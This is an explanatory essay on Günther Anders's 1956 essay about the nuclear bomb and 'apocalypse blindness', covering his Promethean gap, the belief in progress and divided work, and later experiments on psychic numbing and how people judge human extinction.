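# Günther Anders on "apocalypse blindness": why humanity cannot grasp its own possible extinction

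## Anders, the 1956 essay and the threat it describes

Apocalypse blindness is the philosopher Günther Anders's name for the failure to take in, fear or act on the possible end of humanity, even among people who know that it is possible. He set out the idea in an essay on nuclear weapons, *Über die Bombe und die Wurzeln unserer Apokalypse-Blindheit* (Anders, 1956), "On the Bomb and the Roots of Our Apocalypse Blindness". He gave two explanations. The first is that people can make more than they can imagine or feel. The second is that the belief in progress, together with the way modern organisations divide work, has left them unprepared for an end. Both explanations depend on his account of what the bomb is and why nothing earlier in history resembles it.

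### Günther Anders

Anders (1902–1992), a German Jew whose original surname was Stern, took his doctorate in 1924 under Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, and also studied with Martin Heidegger. According to Dries (2019), he then tried to qualify as a university teacher in Frankfurt but failed, partly because of the political situation and partly because Theodor W. Adorno objected. After the Nazis took power, Anders went into exile, first in Paris and from 1936 in the United States, where he lived on odd jobs. He returned to Europe in 1950 and settled in Vienna. His exile influenced the essay, which repeatedly refers to the extermination camps. Anders remarks in it that he escaped becoming a victim of the men who ran them by pure chance.

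Anders was slow to write about the bomb. The website Aphelis reproduces part of a 1982 introduction in which he recalled hearing the radio news of 6 August 1945 and falling into a stupor that lasted for years. He wrote nothing about it until 1952 or 1953, and then little more than a confession that neither he nor anyone else could picture what "we" had produced. The essay's thesis therefore began as a report of his own failure, which he then generalised. He later campaigned against nuclear weapons. In February 1959 a students' committee against nuclear arms invited him to Berlin, and Pollmann, in *The Second Death*, finds in Anders's letters from before the visit that he regarded himself as the intellectual mentor of the West German protests.

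### The essay and its translations

The essay closes the first volume of *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen*, which C. H. Beck published in Munich in 1956. The other essays deal with the shame people feel before their machines, radio and television, and Samuel Beckett's *Waiting for Godot*. Pollmann's *On the Asynchronicity of Günther Anders* reports that Anders told his friend Herbert Marcuse the book was "cobbled together", though he later described all his subsequent work as paraphrase of it.

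The bomb essay has 21 numbered sections. The first is introductory and the rest are grouped into parts, with concluding remarks and appendices at the end. The titles below follow the English translation (Anders 2025).

| Part | Sections | Matter |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 1 | Exaggeration; the "whether" question |
| I. Opening Shock Observations | 2–5 | The power to annihilate; humanity as killable; the loss of the past; responsibility that nobody holds |
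| II. What the Bomb Is Not | 6–10 | Means and ends; guilt; nuclear tests |
| III. The Human Is Smaller Than Itself | 11–12 | The absence of fear; the first explanation |
| IV. Development of Moral Imagination and the Plasticity of Feeling | 13 | Exercises to widen imagination and feeling |
| V. The Historical Roots of Apocalypse Blindness | 14–18 | The second explanation |
| VI. Annihilation and Nihilism | 19–21 | The moral position of those who own the bomb |
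| VII. Concluding Remarks | – | A call for a public oath of non-cooperation |
| VIII. Appendices | – | Whether feelings can change; a portrait of the nihilist |

For almost seventy years English readers had only fragments. The magazine *Dissent* printed a ten-page excerpt, "Reflections on the H Bomb", in spring 1956. "Commandments in the Atomic Age", a July 1957 newspaper piece that restates the main thesis, appeared in English in *Burning Conscience*, Anders's published correspondence with Claude Eatherly, an American pilot involved in the Hiroshima mission. "Theses for the Atomic Age" came out in *The Massachusetts Review* in 1962. Anders had written the theses for students in Berlin who wanted a discussion paper after his two-day seminar in 1959, according to the editor's note in a Spanish version, *Tesis para la Era Atómica*. Christopher John Müller produced the first full translation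 of the 1956 volume, *The Obsolescence of the Human*, and edited it with Christian Dries. The University of Minnesota Press released it on 23 December 2025. According to a review in *Against the Current* (2026), it is the capstone of a growing series of translations, and the time when people knew Anders mainly through his more famous acquaintances has largely passed.

### Exaggeration and the "whether" question

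Anders begins by defending his own style. In §1 he writes that his contemporaries avoid seeing or hearing anything about the bomb, as if they had agreed never to mention it. When people habitually blur or belittle something, he argues, a plain description leaves it blurred, so a true account has to exaggerate it by as much as everyone else understates it. He also thinks people stop listening as soon as the bomb comes up, and that only the sharpest wording has any chance of reaching them. He avoids academic language for a similar reason, since the bomb threatens everyone and not just the universities.

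The rule is hard to apply because a writer who wants to exaggerate the threat by exactly as much as it is usually understated has to know its true size, and Anders holds that nobody really grasps it. He does mark certain sentences as literal, including "We are Titans" and the claim in §7 that means now justify ends, which he says is neither a joke nor a "philosophical exaggeration". For much of the rest, the reader has to work out how much of a sentence he means literally.

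Anders also thinks that the bomb has changed the subject of ethics. Moral philosophers used to ask how people should treat one another and how a society ought to function. Apart from a few despairing nihilists in the nineteenth century, he says, hardly any of them doubted that there would be people, or that there should be. Since the bomb, both are open questions. Anders replaces the "how" questions with the *Ob-Frage*, the "whether" question, which asks whether humanity will go on existing. He grants that it sounds crude. It combines a forecast (will there be people?) with a question of value (should there be?), and the essay takes up the second only much later, in the part on nihilism. The older questions still matter, because whether humanity survives depends a good deal on how governments and citizens behave. But Anders establishes that the "whether" question has priority, since every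 "how" question presupposes that someone will be there to live by the answer.

### The power to end humanity

Theologians had seen creation out of nothing as the proof of God's omnipotence. In §2 Anders argues that people have acquired the counterpart, the power to reduce everything to nothing (*potestas annihilationis*), and that if they still regard anything as infinite, it is this power of their own. Earlier powers, natural or divine, had always spared someone, such as Noah or Lot. Floods and conquerors wiped out cities, empires and entire cultures, but humanity survived. Anders sees no reason to expect the same mercy from the men who now control the bomb, because they are no better than their possible victims at imagining or feeling what they hold, and they see it as a tool for limited interests, sometimes merely those of a party. He concludes that people today, the first Titans, are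 also the first creatures who are mortal as a group and exist only until further notice.

Anders uses "we" loosely in these passages, and he retracts it in §8. Most people, he argues, never wanted, planned or built the bomb, and talk of "the suicide of humanity" gives the few who did a splendid alibi. But he adds that now that people know what the bomb means, anyone who fails to open the eyes of others becomes guilty as well.

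He condenses the historical change into three sentences (§3), each of which he offers as the title of an age:

1. All men are mortal.
2. All men can be killed.
3. Humanity as a whole can be killed.

The second sentence belongs to the world war and the camps. Being killed had become the ordinary way to die, a natural death looked like an enviable privilege, and Abel, the murdered brother, had replaced Adam as the model of human finitude. Anders writes that if someone had hung the sentence "All men are mortal" over the entrance to a gas chamber, victims and guards would have joined in scornful laughter. The third sentence came with the bomb. Its difference from the second is easy to miss. Even if every person is vulnerable, some people could always be left, whereas the third sentence means that there may be no one left at all.

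Anders describes humanity as something that "can be killed" rather than as "mortal," and an endnote directed at his former teacher, Heidegger, partly explains why. Heidegger had argued in *Being and Time* that a person may come to live authentically by facing his or her own death. In the 1950s some writers applied this idea to the nuclear age. Anders calls this thoughtless, because Heidegger had the solitary individual in mind and nothing proves that humanity must die as each of its members must. Worse, in his view, the comparison turns the catastrophe into a chance for the species to become authentic. For Anders, extinction is something people could cause or choose not to cause. He regards the danger as permanent, writing in his concluding remarks that it is never suspended, only postponed, so each generation will hand it on to the next.

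Anders argues that extinction would also erase the past (§4). People have always known that they would die, but they expected to die within something larger that would outlast them, and those who hoped for lasting fame relied on this. Anders compares the famous to passengers with a great reputation on board a ship that nobody on land has heard of. Now the ship itself may sink, taking with it everyone who remembers the dead or might have remembered them, and the dead would die a "second death". "Nothing was" would replace Solomon's "it will have been". Anders supports this by asking what could distinguish a thing that merely was from one that never was, if nobody is there to recall it.

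As a claim about facts, this is false. If nobody remembers a battle, nobody can tell whether it took place, but it still did. Anders infers that there would be no distinction from the fact that nobody would be left to draw it. In the same passage he makes a weaker claim that does not need this inference, that everything people had done or suffered would have been in vain, with no language, love, struggle or sacrifice leading to anything. This is a judgement about value, and one can dispute it, since a happy life may have been worth living even if nothing came after. But it explains why he thinks extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths.

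### Why the bomb is not a means

In the second part of the essay, Anders argues that almost everyone, including the experts and the men in command, wrongly classes the bomb as a "means", a weapon for achieving something. He thinks it belongs to no class, so he describes it by listing what it is not, as negative theologians do with God.

In §6, Anders argues that a means disappears into its end, as a road does on arrival, and no longer counts as a magnitude of its own once the goal is reached. The bomb is too large to disappear in this way. Even its smallest effect would exceed any political or military purpose people could set, and would probably end the setting of purposes altogether, because no one would be left for whom anything could be a means. Anders then considers someone who actually wanted to destroy the world, a modern Herostratus (the man who burned down the temple at Ephesus to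 become famous). Even to this person, further bombs would be useless, since the existing stock already suffices. They would add explosive force but not increase the effect, because people cannot be killed twice. He illustrates the point with a satire in the manner of Swift, about a weapons administrator who goes mad on discovering that his product, however much it improves, always brings about the same end of the world.

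The argument depends on the scale of use. "The smallest effect" fits a general war fought with hydrogen bombs, but it is an exaggeration if it refers to a single bomb of the kind dropped in 1945. The American government dropped two that year for a military purpose, and political life continued. The claim about existing stocks is also empirical, and Anders appeals to the agreement of "all experts" without naming any.

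The other difficulty is deterrence. A government may keep the bomb precisely in order not to use it, and the bomb then seems to be a means after all. Anders half concedes this in §9, where he says that states have used the bomb to exert pressure ever since the war. He argues that merely possessing it amounts to blackmail, even without a spoken threat, and would do so even if its owner were St Francis. But he replies that this blackmail cannot be directed at an enemy alone, because the weapon's effects spread so far that whoever uses it as a threat threatens all of humanity, including their own population. That is a strong objection to deterrence as a policy, but it does not show that the bomb is not a means. It shows that the harm has no upper limit if the threat fails.

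### Tests as historical events

According to Anders, governments also use the bomb in a second way, by testing it. In an experiment, whatever goes wrong is supposed to stay inside the laboratory. Choosing remote coral reefs for nuclear tests was a last attempt to preserve that isolation, and it failed because the laboratory becomes as large as the globe at the moment of the explosion. In the heading of §9, he says that the tests succeed but the testing fails. A rehearsal can no longer be distinguished from the real thing, because fallout enters air, sea, soil and food, and some radioactive substances decay so slowly that a test today may become an emergency for grandchildren. Anders rejects the excuse that doing something once is as good as never doing it, since a country cannot try fascism a single time and then erase the attempt from its history.

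His example is the Japanese tuna boat *Daigo Fukuryū Maru* (*Lucky Dragon No. 5*). On 1 March 1954, the United States set off a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in its Bravo test. According to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Documenting Hiroshima 80 years after A-bombing*, the explosion was about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and the boat was some 160 kilometres to the east with 23 men on board. White ash fell on the crew, who developed radiation sickness. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died. Anders writes that nobody will want to maintain that Kuboyama died experimentally.

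Anders has some of the details wrong. He dates the death to August 1954 and puts the boat 130 kilometres from the explosion. Kuboyama died on 23 September, and *Time*'s *THE ATOM* (1954), in the issue of 4 October, reported the death as the previous week's news. More seriously, the same article says that Kuboyama reportedly had a history of liver trouble and that some doctors apparently questioned whether radiation had killed him, although the official cause was "radiation disease". Anders's argument holds either way, because it requires only that the test harmed people who had no part in it and were far outside the area set aside for it, and the illness of the whole crew shows that it did. *Time* also noted that the explosion had released more energy than the scientists expected, which supports Anders's main point that they could not seal off what they had not correctly predicted.

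His evidence for worldwide harm is weaker. He cites thyroid glands with a hundred times the normal radioactivity as far as 1,500 miles from the test sites, and names iodine-131 as the substance stored in the glands. But iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity in about eight days, so the danger to later generations has to come from other substances. He admits that nobody could yet estimate the extent of the contamination.

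### Two senses of "supraliminal"

At the end of §9 Anders calls the tests "historically supraliminal" (*geschichtlich überschwellig*), a phrase he coins by analogy with "subliminal", below the threshold. Millions of facts are too small for history, and no politician considers them and no historian records them. His example in §10 is the nap he took on an afternoon three years earlier. Other events are too large for history. If Atlantis really sank, its sinking ended a history and so could not become part of one. A nuclear war would also be too large. The preparations still belong to history, because those who make them hope to achieve historical goals, but on the first day of the war the dimension of history would explode along with everything else. Any survivors would live on as "contaminated nature in contaminated nature".

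The Atlantis example is a little awkward, since people know the story only because someone outside Atlantis told it. The island's end was too large for the Atlanteans' own history, but Plato could still include it in his. Human extinction would leave no such outsider, so it fits the definition better than Atlantis does. The tests fit it less well. Newspapers reported Bravo, diplomats argued about compensation, and the American ambassador expressed his sorrow at Kuboyama's death. All this is ordinary history, as Anders had insisted a page earlier. He can say at most that the tests threaten to break the frame of history.

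"Supraliminal" also has a psychological sense, describing an event too large for a person to perceive or feel. The essay expresses this idea in other words. In §12 Anders says that each human faculty has a limit beyond which it no longer registers an increase, and the first appendix concerns the task of taking in what is "too large" (*zu Großes*) for the ordinary capacity of the soul. Psychologists use "supraliminal" in nearly the opposite way, for a stimulus strong enough to notice, whereas Anders has this upper limit in mind.

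An event can be too large to feel without being too large for history. Historians have described the destruction of several large cities, yet on Anders's account no one can feel such destruction in proportion to its size. Whether an event is too large for history depends on what would remain afterwards and whether anyone could record it. Being too large to feel concerns people now, before anything has happened, and this is the sense that bears on apocalypse blindness. Anders reaches it at the close of §10, where he quotes a message from Albert Einstein to Italian atomic scientists warning of general annihilation. He observes that people read it in the newspaper and, as with news in general, did not react at all. He asks whether this was courage, and answers with a proverb from Molussia, a country he invented: "Courage? Lack of imagination!"

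## The first explanation: people can make more than they can imagine or feel

Anders ends the second part of his essay by attributing apocalypse blindness to a lack of imagination. In the third part, he turns to the first of his two explanations, the one he considers more important.

### The missing fear

In §11 of *Über die Bombe und die Wurzeln unserer Apokalypse-Blindheit*, Anders looks for the fear that the situation ought to produce and reports finding none, not even the moderate amount that a flu epidemic would cause.

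Anders disagreed with the fashionable description of his time as the "Age of Anxiety". He thinks the phrase fit the years of dictatorship, camps and burning cities but had become false in the decade since. The word "anxiety" was everywhere in Vienna, Paris, London and New York because writers had borrowed it from Kierkegaard and Heidegger, and it had spread as far as advertisements for sleeping pills. Everyone talked about fear, but he says very few did so because they were afraid. At best, he had met some people who were startled to notice how incapable of fear they were, and a few who were ashamed that they had put down the newspaper and gone back to the next day's worries. He calls his contemporaries "illiterates of fear" and renames the period the age of the inability to fear.

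Anders thinks people failed to grasp the danger partly because the bomb appeared just as the war was ending, when millions could go to bed for the first time in years without fearing the police or an air raid. This may explain why people were calm in 1945, but it is a weaker explanation of why they were still calm in 1956.

Anders relied only on what he happened to observe, and the calm he saw did not last. Oittinen and Säynäjoki (2024), in *Günther Anders*, point out that he wrote before the Cuban missile crisis, after which awareness of nuclear war rose sharply, and that the old unconcern returned during détente. If a crisis can frighten people, then they are able to fear nuclear war, and "inability" is too strong a word. Anders could answer that the fear of the 1960s was still far too small for the danger, and in §11 he does measure fear against the amount that would be fitting. But then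 he is claiming that people fear too little, which is weaker than claiming that they cannot feel the fear, and easier to defend.

### The Promethean gap

In §12 Anders names five human faculties: making, thinking, imagining, feeling and taking responsibility. They differ in capacity and elasticity, and he calls this difference the Promethean gap (*prometheisches Gefälle*).

Capacity is how much a faculty can cope with. Beyond that limit, the faculty stops working or stops registering any increase. People can plan the destruction of a large city without difficulty and carry it out with weapons they have made. When they try to imagine the result, they get a blurred picture of smoke, blood and rubble. Anders says even that is a great deal compared with how little they can feel or take responsibility for when they think of the destroyed city.

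Elasticity is how far a faculty can stretch. People can extend making and thinking as far as they like, but imagination stretches much less and feeling hardly seems to stretch at all. Anders suspects that this is the same fact with a different emphasis. But it also implies that if making keeps growing while feeling barely changes, the gap must widen with every technical advance. Grelz (2026), in *Are We Creating a "World Without Us"?*, translates the term as "Promethean differential" and adds that in early civilisation people could imagine more than they could do. In an endnote Anders makes a similar point about the German word *vorstellen*, to imagine, which literally means to place something in front. Normally the maker imagines the product before it exists, but the bomb came first and people have to imagine it afterwards.

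Anders's best-known formula is that people can murder thousands, imagine perhaps ten dead, and mourn or repent one at most. When he repeats it, he changes the thousands to tens of thousands and remarks that a further increase would be no problem. The numbers are illustrations, not measurements. On these numbers, someone who kills ten thousand people can picture one in a thousand of the victims and mourn one in ten thousand. If a more powerful weapon raises the toll to ten million, the killer still pictures ten and mourns one, so the shares fall to one in a million and one in ten million. This change comes entirely from the weapon, since the killer has not become more callous.

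Anders is less clear about what happens to feeling as the number grows. If a faculty past its limit stops registering increases, grief should level off. But he writes in §12 that the soul "goes on strike" at the thought of the apocalypse, and in §13 that inhibition, fear and remorse shrink in proportion as people's deeds grow. On those descriptions, grief falls. The difference matters in practice because if grief only levels off, there is still some concern to build on.

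Anders does not think unequal faculties are a defect in themselves. It would probably be a biological disadvantage if people could feel as much as they can do. The trouble begins when the faculties drift so far apart that they no longer refer to the same things. Anders gives the example of a bomber pilot who was asked by an interviewer, on his return, what he had been thinking about during the flight. The pilot answered that he couldn't stop thinking about the $175 he still owed on his refrigerator. Anders says it makes no difference whether the answer was cynical or naive.

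The story illustrates the idea well, because the pilot's feelings were about something else altogether, not just too weak for the bombing. But it is poor proof. Anders names neither the man nor the mission, and a person under great strain may cling to a household debt because he knows very well what he is doing. If the pilot was being cynical, he was not blind either, since a cynic understands the question and dodges it.

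In §13 Anders compares the split between what people can make and what they can imagine or feel with older inner conflicts, such as the one between duty and inclination. In those conflicts the two sides had to be in contact to fight, and the person remained whole, at least as their battlefield. Anders thinks the two sides have now lost contact and no longer fight. He recalls the horror people had felt ten years earlier on learning that the same man could work in an extermination camp and be a good father, without either role disturbing the other. He thinks everyone has since become that man's successor.

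### Abstraction, knowledge and competence

Anders expects readers to object that the "gap" is just another name for the familiar difference between abstraction and perception, since people can think about things in general and in large numbers but perceive only what is concrete and close to them. He replies that the two cannot be the same, because destroying a city is not an act of abstraction and imagining its destruction is not an act of perception.

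This is correct as far as it goes, since a bomb is a physical thing and the dead are not a concept. But the objection survives in a slightly different form. Those who plan an attack work with abstractions such as maps, yields and casualty estimates, and they lack a concrete idea of the people concerned. The familiar difference could therefore explain why they feel so little, even if it does not explain how they are able to kill so many. Anders concedes that the two are related and suggests that only a full theory of the gap could explain abstraction, but he does not supply one. He gives a better answer in an endnote, where he says that he wants to find the roots of the failure, and to do more than find them, rather than to discover anything new in psychology. Ancient generals could not mourn ten thousand people either, so the limits of feeling may well be old, but those generals had no way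 to kill everyone.

The gap also separates knowing (*Wissen*) from comprehending (*Begreifen*). Anders considers it indisputable that people know what an atomic war would lead to. But they "only" know it, and such knowledge is closer to ignorance than to comprehension. He suspects that people sometimes cry "I know, I know!" to avoid having to know any more. Some are better informed than others, but nobody adequately comprehends such a war, and the supreme commander is no better off than the infantryman, nor the president than the miner. Anders concludes that nobody is competent in this matter, and that control over the apocalypse is therefore always in the hands of incompetents.

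This argument is too hasty, because even if nobody fully comprehends a nuclear war, some may comprehend it much better than others. Anders remarks in §14 that scientists were the exception to the general calm, which suggests that knowing more did affect what they felt. He also assumes that a decision about the bomb is competent only if the person making it can feel what the bomb would do. People do not require this in other matters. A health official can choose the right vaccination programme from mortality tables without grieving for each person in them. Anders needs a further premise, that knowledge without feeling does not restrain anyone when restraint is most necessary. The premise is plausible for people under pressure to launch, but he does not argue for it. He does establish that a high rank or a security clearance is no evidence of a better grasp.

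### Exercises for the imagination

If the gap causes apocalypse blindness, the remedy is to close it. Nobody can be relied on to make less, so Anders wants people to imagine and feel more. He calls training the moral imagination (*moralische Phantasie*) the decisive moral task of the day. He proposes "moral stretching exercises", in which people deliberately strain their imagination and feeling beyond the usual limits until these match what they can do.

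He admits that he does not know whether this is possible. If our capacity to feel is fixed, the situation is hopeless. But he thinks a moralist may not assume so, because the assumption could rest on laziness or an untested theory of feeling, and only a real attempt can settle the question. He also concedes that the demand is violent. It closely resembles the "human engineering" he attacked earlier in the book, which forces people to adapt to machines. He says the purpose is different, because human engineers want people to conform to the world of devices, whereas he wants people to haul that world back in, as one hauls in a rope.

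Anders says that the exercises themselves cannot be communicated. He describes only the moment before they begin, when a person recites to himself what he has so far failed to imagine or feel and calls across the gap to his reluctant faculties as if they could hear him. He accepts a comparison with the techniques of mystics, except that mystics seek access to another world and his exercises concern an object that people have built.

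Anders says that only the experiment can decide, but he gives no repeatable procedure and no way to tell whether it has worked, which is a serious weakness. Someone who feels overwhelmed after an evening of trying may have grasped the danger a little better or may just be upset.

Anders uses the first appendix to make the idea less strange. He starts from an ordinary German phrase for bracing oneself, *sich auf etwas gefaßt machen*, which suggests that people already prepare themselves for blows too large for them. He then argues that feelings have a history, though they change more slowly than ideas or deeds. Each religion founded a new system of feeling, and nobody could have known the feeling in Giorgione's paintings without the paintings. National Socialist propaganda manufactured feelings on a colossal scale so that its victims would accept the terror more easily. His main example is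 a Bruckner symphony. The music is far larger than everyday life, and the listener's soul expands to take it in. Anders regards the symphony, a human creation, as a device by which people enlarge themselves.

The examples show that feelings change and that people can create new ones, but not that anyone can make concern grow with the number of victims. The symphony fits especially poorly, because moral imagination needs a feeling that outlasts the exercise and is about something outside the person who has it. Anders says that the soul keeps its new size only while it is experiencing the music, and that in music the distinction between the listener and the object breaks down. The propaganda example is closer in scale to what he wants, but there a party produced the feelings in other people to stop them from seeing clearly.

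### Numbers of victims in experiments

Psychologists later tested something close to Anders's formula. Paul Slovic calls the effect psychic numbing, a term the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton had used in his work on survivors of Hiroshima. In Slovic's account, each further life at risk adds less to people's concern than the one before, and concern may collapse when the numbers are very large. In an experiment he published with David Fetherstonhaugh and others in 1997, students valued aid that would save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp more highly when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000. They were apparently responding to the proportion saved. This supports Anders's view that feeling does not follow the size of a disaster, although a fixed limit on feeling of one or ten victims would not predict it.

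Scope insensitivity is the finding that people's concern grows far less than the number at stake. In the standard example, from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. A hundredfold increase in birds raised the sum by a tenth, as one would expect if concern levels off. But each group saw only one of the numbers, and the respondents may have been stating what they would give to a good cause in general.

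Anders's remark that people can mourn one victim at most resembles the "identifiable victim effect", the idea that people help a single identified person more readily than a group or a statistic. Recent results on this are mixed. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) found no difference between charitable appeals about one victim and appeals about many, and suggests that differences in people's analytical skills and motives for giving may account for some of the conflicting findings. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (2024) describes a series of experiments in which a picture or description of one child mostly failed to raise the amount people were willing to give. In one experiment, a personal letter from bereaved parents lowered the amount compared with a description of a hospital's work. The same kinds of material did produce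 stronger emotion. The last study also found "compassion fade", a decline in concern as the number of people in need rises, which fits the passages where Anders says that feeling shrinks.

Anders wants people to feel more because he expects them to act differently once they do. The participants felt more without giving more, which is a problem for his remedy. But donating to sick children is very different from responding to nuclear weapons. The participants also had not caused the suffering, so the results are not evidence about remorse or responsibility, which are half of his formula.

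### How people judge extinction

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people directly about human extinction. Of 183 Americans, 78% called it bad, and the average participant felt strongly that it needs to be prevented (6.0 on a 1-to-7 scale). The researchers then used a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead. Anyone who chose the second regarded extinction as uniquely bad, because only the last step takes away humanity's future. Other groups answered altered versions. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, from samples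 of 1,251 British and 855 American participants.

| Version | British | American |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants have a very long and very good future | 77% | 67% |

All the differences from the standard version were significant except the American result for sterility. Another group consisted of 28 people who regarded reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or of permanently losing humanity's prospects) as their most important cause. Of these, 24 found extinction uniquely bad in the standard version.

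This seems to support Anders, who insisted on the difference between killing every individual and killing humanity as a whole, since most people give that difference less weight than he did. But Schubert and colleagues explain the result differently than he would. They think that participants feel strongly for the victims and therefore concentrate on the immediate deaths, four-fifths of which already occur in the first catastrophe. When the victims are zebras, for whom people presumably feel less, more participants notice what is special about extinction. If this is right, stretching people's sympathy for the dead could make them overlook the lost future even more. A short written reminder roughly doubled the share who noticed what is special about extinction. Reading a reminder is much easier than the exercises Anders had in mind, but it changed a judgement, and nobody measured whether it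 changed a feeling. The majority also need not be blind, since someone may have thought carefully about the future and still believe that the deaths of living people matter more than the absence of people who would never exist.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, also asked how much priority people give to preventing it. Asked about extinction alone, 63% of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. When 251 others ranked it among eight issues, it came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order. Those who agreed in the first group may have known about the danger without being able to imagine or feel it.

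The researchers also tried to change people's minds. They asked half of 1,000 participants to consider a threat to a city of a million people and say how likely the disaster would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. These participants then answered the same question for all of humanity. This sequence, which resembles a small stretching exercise, lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. But when the same participants divided limited resources between extinction risks and other issues, they gave extinction no significantly higher priority than the control group did. In another experiment, with 568 participants, ten to fifteen minutes of training in multiplying an event's probability by its consequences did not change priorities either.

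Anders would say that these people know more but comprehend no better. Coleman and colleagues mention other possible explanations, such as that people think relieving present suffering is more urgent, or doubt that anyone can find measures that work. It is also uncertain how much the participants knew beforehand. The median American estimate of the chance of extinction within a century was 5%, which is high for a danger that ranks below law and order. But the researchers warn that such estimates may depend heavily on the wording of the question, and in an earlier study only 3.1% of participants expected extinction within a hundred years. Anders assumed that people know about the danger and only fail to comprehend it, but many of them may not believe that it will happen.

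## The second explanation: belief in progress and divided work

Many people may not expect humanity to end at all. Anders's second explanation might account for this, while the limits of imagination and feeling would not. In §§14–18 of the essay on the bomb, he argues that people came to expect no end because they believed in progress, and that through modern work they learned not to ask what they are helping to bring about.

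### No place for a bad end

Anders begins with the revolutionaries of the twentieth century (§14), who promised to end history in a classless society or a thousand-year Reich. Millions believed them. In earlier times, he says, anyone who hoped for the kingdom of God also feared the judgement that would come first, but the revolutionaries kept the hope without the fear. People trusted Hitler as a saviour but would not believe anyone who predicted disaster, and when the disaster came they could not grasp it.

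Anders traces this to the belief that history improves automatically. Someone who holds this belief thinks only in comparatives, so whatever is bad is merely not yet better and will soon be past. Since improvement can always continue, they expect no final state, not even heaven. They cannot conceive of a "bad end" because they recognise neither anything truly bad nor any end. Anders anticipates the reply that nineteenth-century thinkers, above all Hegel, gave the negative an enormous role. He answers that Hegel's negativity keeps history moving and never ends it, much as Goethe's Mephistopheles always wants evil and always brings about good.

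Many Europeans had stopped believing in progress by 1956, but Anders argues that the belief still shaped them, because attitudes change more slowly than opinions. In his endnotes he adds that the belief was flourishing in the United States and Russia, and that writers who had lost it, such as Céline and Beckett, treated the present as hell instead of expecting a catastrophe. They could picture no future except progress, so they gave up the future altogether, and Anders concludes that even nihilists are apocalypse-blind.

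This makes the theory hard to refute, since both believers and former believers count as confirming it. A fair test would compare them with people who never held the belief, but Anders only conjectures that probably no generation before the eighteenth century would have been so badly prepared. He thinks those generations' fear of hell was closer in size to the fear now called for than anything people felt under dictators or bombs. But a person who fears hell expects to go on existing, and someone who expects God to end the world may see no reason to prevent it. It is also not blindness to think extinction unlikely if the risk is in fact small.

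In §15 Anders extends the argument to individual death. He argues that believers in progress cover death up because it does not fit their belief. He says that in America undertakers put make-up on corpses, and cemeteries advertise on motorways and in the subway as if they were holiday resorts, so that dying looks like a change of residence. His other example is Darwinism, which he reads as turning death into a "sieve" that helps stronger life to prevail. He thinks it would be unfair to expect people who treat death this way to grasp the end of everyone.

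Anders admits he picked both examples at random. They fit poorly with what he says in §3 about violent death in the war and the camps. Europeans who had lived through those years had hardly lost sight of death, so the argument applies better to the Americans than to his neighbours in Vienna.

### The unborn as neighbours

Anders says believers in progress were short-sighted about the future because they thought it would arrive by itself and be better (§16). His readers think of the year 1967 as "future" but not the year 2500, and nobody seems concerned about the people who will live then.

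This narrow horizon did little harm while people could not affect anything beyond it. But what they do today may end history in their great-grandchildren's time or later. Anders compares the distant future to an enemy who is out of sight but within range of one's weapons, and in that sense already present. He therefore wants people to widen their sense of time as well as their imagination. He asks them to regard the whole stretch of time they can affect as their own, as someone on a mountain takes in a landscape, without having to predict anything. He quotes a saying from his invented Molussia that tells people to greet the unborn as their neighbours.

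The saying fits radioactive contamination well, because people not yet born will live with it, but it fits extinction less well. If humanity ends next year, the people of 2500 will never exist, so it is unclear who the neglected neighbours are. Anders needs a separate argument that a future without people would be bad.

### Powerlessness and work

In §17 Anders calls his inquiry a "moralistic theory of knowledge", since he is looking for the causes of something that fails to happen, which makes sense only if it ought to happen. He argues that what people can grasp depends on what concerns them, which in turn depends on what they can do. He changes the German proverb "What I don't know doesn't bother me" into "What I can't do is none of my business". The division of labour, property relations, pressure on opinion and political force keep people from having a say in most things. Unless they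 expressly resist, they soon stop taking those things in.

His evidence is the behaviour of Germans under Hitler. He thinks many thousands of them probably knew about the extermination camps, but that whether they knew is the wrong question. Doing anything about the camps was ruled out from the start, so they lived on as though they did not know. He thinks his contemporaries do the same with the bomb.

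The mechanism is plausible, and it could help explain why people give low priority to preventing extinction. But cause and effect could be reversed, since a person who does not want to know about a crime has good reason to tell himself that he could not have stopped it.

The longest part of the explanation concerns work (§18). Anders says that most people no longer act. They take part in running an organisation too large for them to survey, in a way that is neither fully active nor fully passive, which he calls mediality. A worker contributes daily to the firm's goals without knowing them or needing to. Borrowing from Marx, Anders says that the worker does not even "own" the picture of what he is producing. His day ends when the siren sounds, whether or not anything is finished. Aristotle distinguished activities with a goal outside themselves, such as cooking, from those done for their own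 sake, such as going for a walk. Anders says that people working at machines, like people out for a walk, no longer aim at an outside goal.

Such work calls for conscientiousness and has no use for conscience. People regard working as moral in itself and the product as morally neutral, even if it is poison gas, and they would think a clerk a fool if he resigned because he objected to what the firm made. Anders draws four consequences for apocalypse blindness:

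- Workers let themselves be carried along and assume that things will go on without them having to answer for it.
- They repeat the same steps without pursuing a goal, so they have no real sense of a future, and hence none of its end.
- They have learned to work without scruples and do so with a good conscience.
- They think every product is neutral, so the claim that one product is absolutely immoral sounds silly to them.

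He had already applied this to the use of the bomb in §5. So many offices would contribute small steps that no one person would have done it, although everyone would have done something. Each specialist sees only his own step and performs it carefully, yet the combined result can be monstrous. As the Molussians say, "Dirt divided by a thousand is clean." Accusing such a specialist of lacking a conscience would make no more sense than accusing a hand of cowardice.

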